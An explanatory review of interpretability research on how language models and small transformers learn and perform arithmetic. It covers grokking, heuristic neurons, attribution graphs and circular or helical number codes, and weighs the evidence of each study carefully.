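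More recent studies support this order. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites a 2025 finding by Chang and Bergen that language models early on form a small subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same order in networks that generate images by removing noise. *Position* also suggests that networks may be biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns may happen to be simple in natural data. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a pattern that involves fewer tokens will match more of the text.

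Simplicity bias and mutual information both predict that a network learning addition will learn the link between the hundreds digit of one addend and the thousands digit of the answer before it learns the rule for the units digit. The link involves only two digits, while the units rule involves five, counting the answer's, and any four of those five look completely random.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how well frequency-based rules describe a trained model's predictions. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and, for each one, either keeps it, drops it or allows any substitute. The rule then predicts the token that most often followed that pattern in the training text. After "Roxy loved to", for example, a rule that accepted any name in place of "Roxy" predicted "play", as the model did, although the story continued with "climb".

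For each token, Nguyen looked at the model's prediction and then picked the rule that best matched it from as many as 378 candidates. The chosen rule's top choice was the same as the model's for 79 per cent of tokens in simple children's stories and 68 per cent in Wikipedia. But a single fixed procedure, which used the longest recent context that also appeared in the training data, matched only 57 per cent in the stories. Nguyen stresses that the rules describe the predictions without explaining why a particular rule fits. They do show how the predictions changed during training, first moving closer to the short-context rules and later away from them towards the longer-context ones.

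### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples first and learns a general method much later. Power and colleagues discovered this pattern, known as grokking, in 2021. At first, the network gets every training example right but does badly on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it starts to get the new ones right too.

A standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

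*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits. One memorises the training examples, while the other carries out a general procedure, which for modular addition uses trigonometric functions. Both give the right answers on the training data, but one needs larger parameter values than the other.

Training pulls the parameters in two directions. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit of the right answer grows, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, penalises large parameters. In the version Varma and colleagues analyse, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The square root of this sum is called the parameter norm, and a circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm.

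Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to give the right answer a certain lead, and the general circuit needs a norm of 6 for the same lead. Half the squared norm is 50 for the memorising circuit and 18 for the general one. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the training answers are already correct. The delay occurs because the general circuit is learned more slowly. When Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits that were learned equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss and there was no grokking. Why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks is still an open question.

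The amount of data matters because each additional example gives the memorising circuit more to store, while the general circuit already covers it. With very few examples, memorising needs a smaller parameter norm to produce a given logit than the general procedure does, but above a critical number of examples it needs a larger one. Varma and colleagues checked this by training networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. The norm these networks needed for a given logit grew with the number of examples, whereas it stayed the same for networks that used the general procedure.

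The theory also predicted that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tried this and saw accuracy on new examples collapse to nearly zero once the training set fell below a critical size. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect that size. Near the critical size, they also found a few networks that switched late but only partly, one of which reached 83 per cent accuracy on new examples. These results are impressive for the theory because nobody had reported either effect before.

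This account is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits. They also expect a sharp switch from memorising to the general procedure only when there is no intermediate solution to learn. For ordinary arithmetic, heuristics are intermediate solutions, and Nikankin and colleagues found that early checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B already used them.

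### Are transformers rule learners?

In a blog post, Zhong, who co-wrote *Shattered Compositionality*, drew the stronger conclusion that "transformers are not rule learners" unless their training data include carefully designed reasoning. He cites the reverse order of learning, which persisted in larger models, and the narrowing bell curve of errors.

Grokking is a counterexample. Varma and colleagues studied single-layer transformers trained on modular addition problems and their answers, with no reasoning included. The networks still learned a procedure that worked on every new pair of numbers, and researchers have identified that procedure inside such networks. Modular addition is a tiny task, but it is enough for a counterexample because the claim was about transformers in general.

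Zhong's own results are also hard to reconcile with it. He reports that errors on four-number sums fall to about zero with enough training. There are a trillion such sums and the training set contained a million, so almost every test sum was new. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, the main model had enough capacity to memorise all the training answers, but that would not have helped with new sums. To get the units digit right, it needed something equivalent to adding the four units digits and dropping the tens. This could be a table, since there are only 10,000 combinations of units digits and each appears about a hundred times in the training set, but the table would still be an exact rule for the last digit of every sum.

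We can't tell what a finished network does from the order in which it learned, because it may start with rough estimates and end with an exact procedure. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on sums with intermediate steps written out. The fuller version, which included the total of each column, cut training from about 60,000 training steps to 1,000, but the model still learned the thousands digit first. If Zhong's exception covers that model, learning the highest digit first is not evidence that a model has failed to learn a rule.

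The network's near-perfect scores on two-number sums with a carry in every column suggest that it handles carries reliably. It scored 95 per cent on the four-number version, whereas a correct algorithm would make no mistakes. Either a precise set of heuristics or an imperfect algorithm could produce both scores. Determining which one the network uses would require examining its internal computation, which Zhao and colleagues did not do.

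## How neurons store heuristics and combine them into an answer

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and each neuron in them can link a pattern in the input to a set of likely outputs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested this view on ordinary text in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), and Nikankin and colleagues later applied it to arithmetic.

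### Keys and values

A neuron's key determines which inputs activate it, and its value is the vector it adds to the internal state. Both are as long as the state itself. For a state x, a layer computes

layer output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i. The product x · kᵢ is large when the state contains a lot of what the key picks out. In the simplest version, f turns negative scores into zero. If two neurons score 2 and −1, the layer adds twice the first neuron's value and nothing from the second. Llama 3 models calculate the activation by multiplying two such scores, but they use the values in the same way. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the state has dimensions.

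Unlike a lookup table, the layer blends the values of every neuron that matches to some degree.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning. One neuron responded to text that broke off partway through a time range, as in "from 7:00 pm Friday until". The 25 strongest examples may make a neuron seem more selective than it is, because they exclude text that activates it weakly.

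Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each value to see what it promotes. They then checked whether its top token matched the next token in the neuron's strongest training example. The tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from random guessing. A few neurons therefore store a complete rule for predicting a particular word after a particular pattern, but most do something less direct.

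On new text, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. This can happen because the layer adds its neurons' outputs together, so a token that many neurons promote slightly can score higher than one that a single neuron promotes strongly.

### From 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin and colleagues used the problem "226 − 68 =" as their main example. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The operands ran from 0 to 300, and every answer fit in one token. For each operation, they used 100 problems that the model got right to search for the circuit, and another 100 to evaluate it.

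In Llama 3 8B, the first feed-forward layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the operands and the operator to the last position. With three more heads, which differ by operation, the circuit handles addition, subtraction or division well. Multiplication needs 20 heads in all.

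The feed-forward layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in these layers one at a time, very few had a large effect. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, and setting the rest to their average values preserved most of the model's performance. Different operations use partly different neurons. On average, 54 per cent of the neurons that mattered for either of two operations mattered for both.

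One important neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and its value raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic, because the activation depends on both operands and the value raises the logits of plausible answers. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its value often carries information for later layers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 activates on addition problems with small operands, but the numbers whose logits its value raises most, including 922, 169 and 41, have no clear pattern.

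By looking at plots of when neurons activate, the researchers identified five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron activates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 8, favouring 192, 384 and 288 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Result with 6 as its tens digit, favouring 164, 163 and 464 |
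| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | In subtraction, favouring 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Result of 4, 5 or 7 |

Rules of these types can single out 158 without any borrowing between columns. The range neuron raises the logits of 31 numbers. A digit-pattern neuron for results ending in 8 would raise 158, 168 and 178 above the others, and one for results with 5 as the tens digit would then give 158 the highest logit. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but Nikankin and colleagues argue that these small increases add up to the answer, which is what they mean by a bag of heuristics.

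### How the neurons got their labels

To check whether a neuron implements a heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues first list the problems to which the heuristic applies. If there are 1,000, they take the 1,000 problems on which the neuron is most active and count how many appear on both lists. They label the neuron with that heuristic if at least 60% do. For a direct heuristic, they instead rank the problems by how much the neuron promotes the right answer, which is its activation multiplied by the logit its value vector gives that answer.

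For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons the researchers tested received at least one label. This probably overstates how many implement a clear rule. The researchers chose the 0.6 threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and it is much easier to reach with a broad rule than a narrow one. About half of all first operands are even, so a neuron whose activity didn't depend on whether numbers were odd or even would still overlap by about 0.5 with the rule "the first operand is even". An unrelated neuron would overlap by only about 0.1 with the rule "the first operand is between 150 and 180". Each neuron also had many chances to match, because the list included rules for every remainder of eleven divisors and for intervals of several lengths.

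### Switching heuristics off

Ablation gives better evidence that the labels describe what the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues first removed all the neurons with a given label, then tested the model on 100 problems to which the labelled heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the first set, and by less on the second. The model still got most problems right, perhaps because other heuristics also raise the logit of the answer. Some neurons also fail to activate on problems that their label covers, so removing them makes no difference to those problems.

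The second experiment removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, the researchers found the heuristics that should apply and removed the neurons that matched them best. For 226 − 68, these would include the heuristics for an even first operand and for a result between 150 and 180. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Since both groups of neurons were the same size, the difference in accuracy shows that the labels help predict which neurons a problem depends on.

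### Wrong answers and the growth of the bag

Llama 3 8B answered 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications correctly. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the errors occurred because too few heuristics applied to a problem or because those that applied promoted the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. But in total, those neurons raised the logit of the right answer slightly less than they did on the problems it got right.

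This is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the difference was small and we would expect the right answer to receive less support anyway when the model gets a problem wrong. The analysis does not explain why a rule works for one pair of numbers and fails for another.

The researchers also traced the heuristics back through the training of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons took on their roles gradually. At the earlier checkpoints, those already in place accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing the neurons relevant to a problem ruined accuracy at every checkpoint, so the researchers saw no sign of a different early mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

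Pythia-6.9B is bad at arithmetic. After training, it got only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. It got 75 per cent of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. Its training history therefore shows how heuristics develop in a weak model, but not whether a stronger model might replace them later. The tests on Llama 3 70B help here, because that model got 99 per cent of subtractions and multiplications right and still depended on heuristic neurons. However, those tests covered only the finished model, not its development during training.

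### Categories chosen by people

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their heuristic types reflect the patterns people can recognise, and they would prefer a method without this bias. The unlabelled 9 per cent of neurons had no clear pattern but still affected the answers. Researchers can also describe the same neurons in different ways. Some explain addition through codes that place numbers on circles or helices, and Nikankin and colleagues regard one such account as a partial view of the mechanism they found.

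A more basic problem is that single neurons may be the wrong thing to label. A neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, and a concept may involve many neurons. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's state with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this step is necessary.

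Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing singular or plural verbs, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" rather than "do". They used the activations of individual neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used the summed output of a whole feed-forward layer. Using individual neurons made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, as few as with sparse autoencoder features.

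They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. A language model had already written a description of each one, and a separate model had scored the descriptions against the neurons' real activations. When the researchers suppressed a group of neurons with descriptions related to Texas, Llama named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron made Llama's top answer the state instead of its capital.

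This work makes neurons more credible as units of analysis and reduces the need for people to invent the labels. The researchers still used their own judgement to pick out 23 of the 257 neurons for their "particularly meaningful descriptions" and sort them into groups. The neurons in these circuits also affect one another, which a list of separate rules leaves out. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections between them to recover just over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

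### The same sums in symbols, words and code

If the labels describe stable roles, a neuron should keep its role when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by writing each problem as a symbolic expression, a word problem and Python code. Accuracy depended on the form. The 8B model got 75 per cent of multiplications right as symbolic expressions, 97 per cent as code and 65 per cent as word problems.

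For each form, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction if the circuit was large enough. Removing them sharply reduced it, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

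Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in another form but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications. They conclude that most of these failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

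That conclusion is reasonable for the last stage of the calculation. But in the successful run, the model may have computed the answer before these neurons activated. Copying their activations would then copy the answer too, so the experiment can't show how the model computed it.

The same problem affects the heuristic labels. For symbolic addition in the 8B model, nearly four in five of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to the shared neurons concern the result rather than the operands. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 might compare the operands roughly, or respond to a result that earlier layers have already produced. The example from Nikankin and colleagues is in layer 24, and their probes could already read the answer from layer 16 onwards. Removing the neuron would hurt performance in either case. The ablations therefore show that these neurons help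 write the answer, but leave some doubt about how much of the calculation the neurons do.

The evidence that neurons keep stable roles is also mixed. A neuron can have several labels, and on average only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same set in all three forms (53.9 per cent for addition and 20.1 per cent for multiplication). But between any two forms, a neuron's labels overlapped by 75 per cent on average, well above chance. The study used the same human-made categories and 0.6 threshold as Nikankin and colleagues, so it tests whether the labels are consistent, not whether they describe the neurons best.

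### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families which of two lengths or weights was larger. One exact method is to add the difference between the logarithms of the numbers to the difference between the logarithms of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numbers differ by 1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and those of the units differ by 2 in favour of 1.2 m. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

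The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues measured how much more likely each model was to give one answer than the other, then tried to predict this preference from weighted sums of different cues. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths show how much of the variation in this preference each set of cues explained.

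| Cues | All comparisons | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Each quantity converted to a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The crude cues in the last row predict the model's preference best, especially in near-ties. When two lengths in different metric units are nearly equal, the one with the larger number must have the smaller unit. The two cues then favour different answers, and the model's choice depends mostly on how much weight it gives to each. The gap in the first column is weaker evidence, because the exact total was fitted with a straight line and would predict poorly if the model's preference levelled off for large differences.

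Sasaki and colleagues also define a heuristic formally. Let g be the correct comparison rule and f a rule based on simple, interpretable cues. Then f is a heuristic if there is at least one pair of quantities for which

f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂)

"The larger number wins" is a heuristic because it fails for 110 cm and 1.2 m. The definition covers a rule that is wrong once in a million cases as well as one that is wrong half the time. Their counterpart to the bag is a weighted sum of cues:

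A(q₁, q₂) = w₁c₁(q₁, q₂) + … + wₘcₘ(q₁, q₂)

Such a sum can be exactly right even if each cue would fail on its own. Adding the exact number difference and the exact unit difference with equal weights always gives the correct answer, just as the size rule and the last-digit rule together gave 72.

This matters for Sasaki and colleagues' causal test. They looked for parts of the internal state that carried the number difference and the unit difference, replaced them with the corresponding parts from other prompts, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This worked better than swapping parts that represented each quantity on a common scale. The predictions came from adding the two exact differences, which is a correct method. The test therefore suggests that the models compare number with number and unit with unit instead of first converting both quantities, but the evidence that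 they do so inexactly comes from the models' errors and the table above. Sasaki and colleagues say their account does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

Their choice of models helps with one limitation of the arithmetic studies. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Naganna and colleagues tested models that read numbers digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models might work differently, because the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating the digits. In the comparison task, the pattern was similar in Qwen3, which mostly reads one digit at a time, and OLMo 3, which mainly reads groups of three. But comparing quantities doesn't require carrying, so a digit-by-digit model could still use a different method for addition.

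## How language models add: approximate size, exact last digit and circular number codes

Labelling neurons one at a time does not show how they affect each other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. The graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit.

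### Two pathways to 95

To see what each feature responds to, Lindsey and colleagues recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On the size pathway, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit pathway, a feature for a number ending in 9 activates a feature for the pair of endings 6 and 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

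The size estimate is three too low, but any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95. Neither pathway carries a 1 from the units to the tens, although when someone asks the model how it got 95, its answer includes that step.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, because it works like one entry in a table of final digits. The model has to detect particular pairs of final digits first because a simple feature can't detect a sum directly. Suppose a feature gives each number a score, adds the two scores and activates when the total is above zero. To detect a sum of 5, it must activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so those four scores must add up to more than zero. The same four scores make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be above zero, and the feature will also activate for a sum of 4 or 6.

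Anthropic's researchers tested the pathways by setting features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway shut down, but the feature for sums near 92 was mostly unaffected. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the size pathway but not the last-digit pathway. These results support the split into two pathways, but the exact wrong answers are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing the features for the 9 should lead the model to add 6 + 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but it answered 91.

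Lindsey and colleagues also say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

### The same feature in tables and citations

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also activates in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it activated just before the end time of a measurement that had started at minute 6. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely next number was 45. The feature also activated in a column of costs that rose by about $9,000 per row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

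The best example of the model reusing its addition features is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the year of publication. The graph for this citation includes features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, along with five features from the graphs for ordinary sums. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence of reuse, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

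The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given a line of code that computes (4 + 5) × 3, it correctly outputs 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues have not worked out how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

### Adding by rotation

Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so they fit on a circle. If the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5.

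Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network that adds in this way. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, the task used to study grokking, with 30 per cent of the possible pairs as training data. The network stores each number as cosines and sines, which it combines using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

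sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For 6 and 9 on the circle of digits, the cosines are −0.809 and 0.809, and both sines are −0.588. The first identity gives −0.654 − 0.346 = −1, and the second gives 0.476 − 0.476 = 0. Those are the cosine and sine of 180 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

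cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1. On the circle of digits, the neighbouring answers 4 and 6 still score 0.81, so with a single circle the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. The network trained by Nanda and colleagues adds up scores from five circles, each with a different value of w. All five scores peak at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

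The evidence that the network uses this method is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it.

Circles can also work for ordinary sums if one of them is large enough to represent size. The table below scores some possible answers to 36 + 59 on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, weighting each circle equally.

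| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.992 | 1.49 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Each of the three smaller circles gives 95, 85 and 45 the same score, because those numbers all end in 5. The largest circle gives 95 a higher score than 85 but nearly the same score as 94. Together, the circles provide an exact last digit and an approximate size, like the two pathways in Haiku.

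Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the clock in later work from 2023. They showed that networks can learn other methods for the same task, including one they called the pizza, and found that one network can run several methods in parallel. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises their work.

The clock method multiplies cosines and sines, whereas the pizza method uses half the combined angle. A network can get this by adding two points on the circle as vectors. The digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees, so their vectors add up to one pointing at 270 degrees, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 540 degrees, which is the position of 5. The method fails on a circle when the two numbers are opposite each other, as 2 and 7 are on the circle of digits, because their vectors cancel. The network then has to rely on its other circles.

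### A helix in larger models

The network for modular addition learned nothing else, so it might have had little in common with a model trained on general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that each model represents a number a approximately as

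state = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine values, and the fitted matrix C turns them into a vector with as many entries as the model's internal state. The cosines and sines place the number on four circles. The first value, a itself, grows steadily, and combining this with the circular motion produces a helix.

To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal state at that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real state for the right number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect, which suggests that the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

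GPT-J then adds in stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers use it to raise the logit of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but note that, as the pizza method shows, such a step can be implemented in many ways.

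The helix also doesn't fully explain how the models represent numbers. It did worse than a general-purpose summary of the state (its main directions of variation) on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Even for addition, the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that these models may combine the clock with other methods.

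### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models represent months on a circle, so a more obvious method would be to start at August, at 240 degrees, and turn another 180 degrees to reach February.

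Their best evidence comes from activation patching between different kinds of question. They copied the part of the layer 18 state that carries the answer to 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months. The model tended to answer February, and such transfers worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly on its own. When they instead copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. These transfers never produced a month, and they produced the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

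A sum of 3 and a sum of 15 both lead to March, but the transfers produced different numbers for them. So at this stage the model represents the sum and has not yet converted it to a month. The later conversion helps explain some of its mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, the transfer still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

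The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, fit a circular code. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in the model's state. All these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit here because calculations with months never require one.

They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that handle sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When they were kept and the rest of the layer's neurons were switched off, accuracy was 86 per cent. The neurons form groups. Each group's activity repeats with one period, and the group writes to the circle with that period. On the period-5 circle, for example, 8 is at position 3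 and 6 is at position 1, so their sum, 14, is at position 4, the remainder when 14 is divided by 5.

The circles alone did not fully control the answer. Feucht and colleagues could change the month by moving the state to another sum's position on the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work for general readers, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The study also covers only one model and only forward steps in time, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

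### Separate digits and uncertain carries

*Modular Arithmetic* reports a finer division than Haiku's two pathways, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In one test, the researchers gave a model 347 + 231 (= 578) and replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity for 261 + 512 (= 773). The model answered 573, changing only the last digit.

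In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in Llama 3 70B. The experiment therefore shows that the digits are partly separable, but it doesn't isolate a small mechanism for each, because on average about 60 per cent of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B belong to at least one of the groups. Its main tests used only sums without carries, where the digits are independent. The researchers report, based on further tests of Llama 3 8B, that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

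A model that writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, has to allow for a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three 10-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down to a whole number. The potential is

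r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer starts with 6.

An estimate of 1.51 leaves plenty of room for error, but a small error can push an estimate of 0.99 above 1. The model then adds a carry that should not be there, and the digit comes out one too high. Wen and colleagues found that mistakes clustered near these thresholds. In a two-dimensional map of the model's final-layer states, wrong answers mostly lay between the group for the correct digit and the group for a neighbouring one.

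That part of the map is weak evidence, because the model chooses its output directly from the final-layer state, and a near miss will naturally lie between two answers. The order of the points is more informative. Among states with the same column sum, position changed smoothly with the carry potential, so the model seems to keep information about how close a carry is as well as whether there is one. Qwen3-4B reads numbers digit by digit but appears to use an approximate size for the carry, so a model that reads numbers this way evidently doesn't have to use the schoolbook method.

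### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models trained on general text learn mathematical algorithms, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they rely on a bag of heuristics. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

Whether GPT-J has an algorithm for these sums depends partly on what the word means. It gets only 80.5 per cent of them right, so it does not have an algorithm in the strict sense, but it might still be carrying out a general method imprecisely. Finding many partial contributions doesn't rule out an algorithm. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, most neurons deal with a single frequency and no single frequency gives a clear answer, but their contributions add up to a method that works on nearly every pair of numbers.

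This suggests that the two accounts could both be right, with the bag of heuristics describing individual neurons and the clock describing what they compute together. Each neuron that looks like a separate heuristic would read part of a circular code. A neuron that reads the period-2 circle would activate for even results, and one that reads the period-10 circle would activate more for certain last digits. One that reads the period-100 circle could respond to a range of results or to a particular tens digit.

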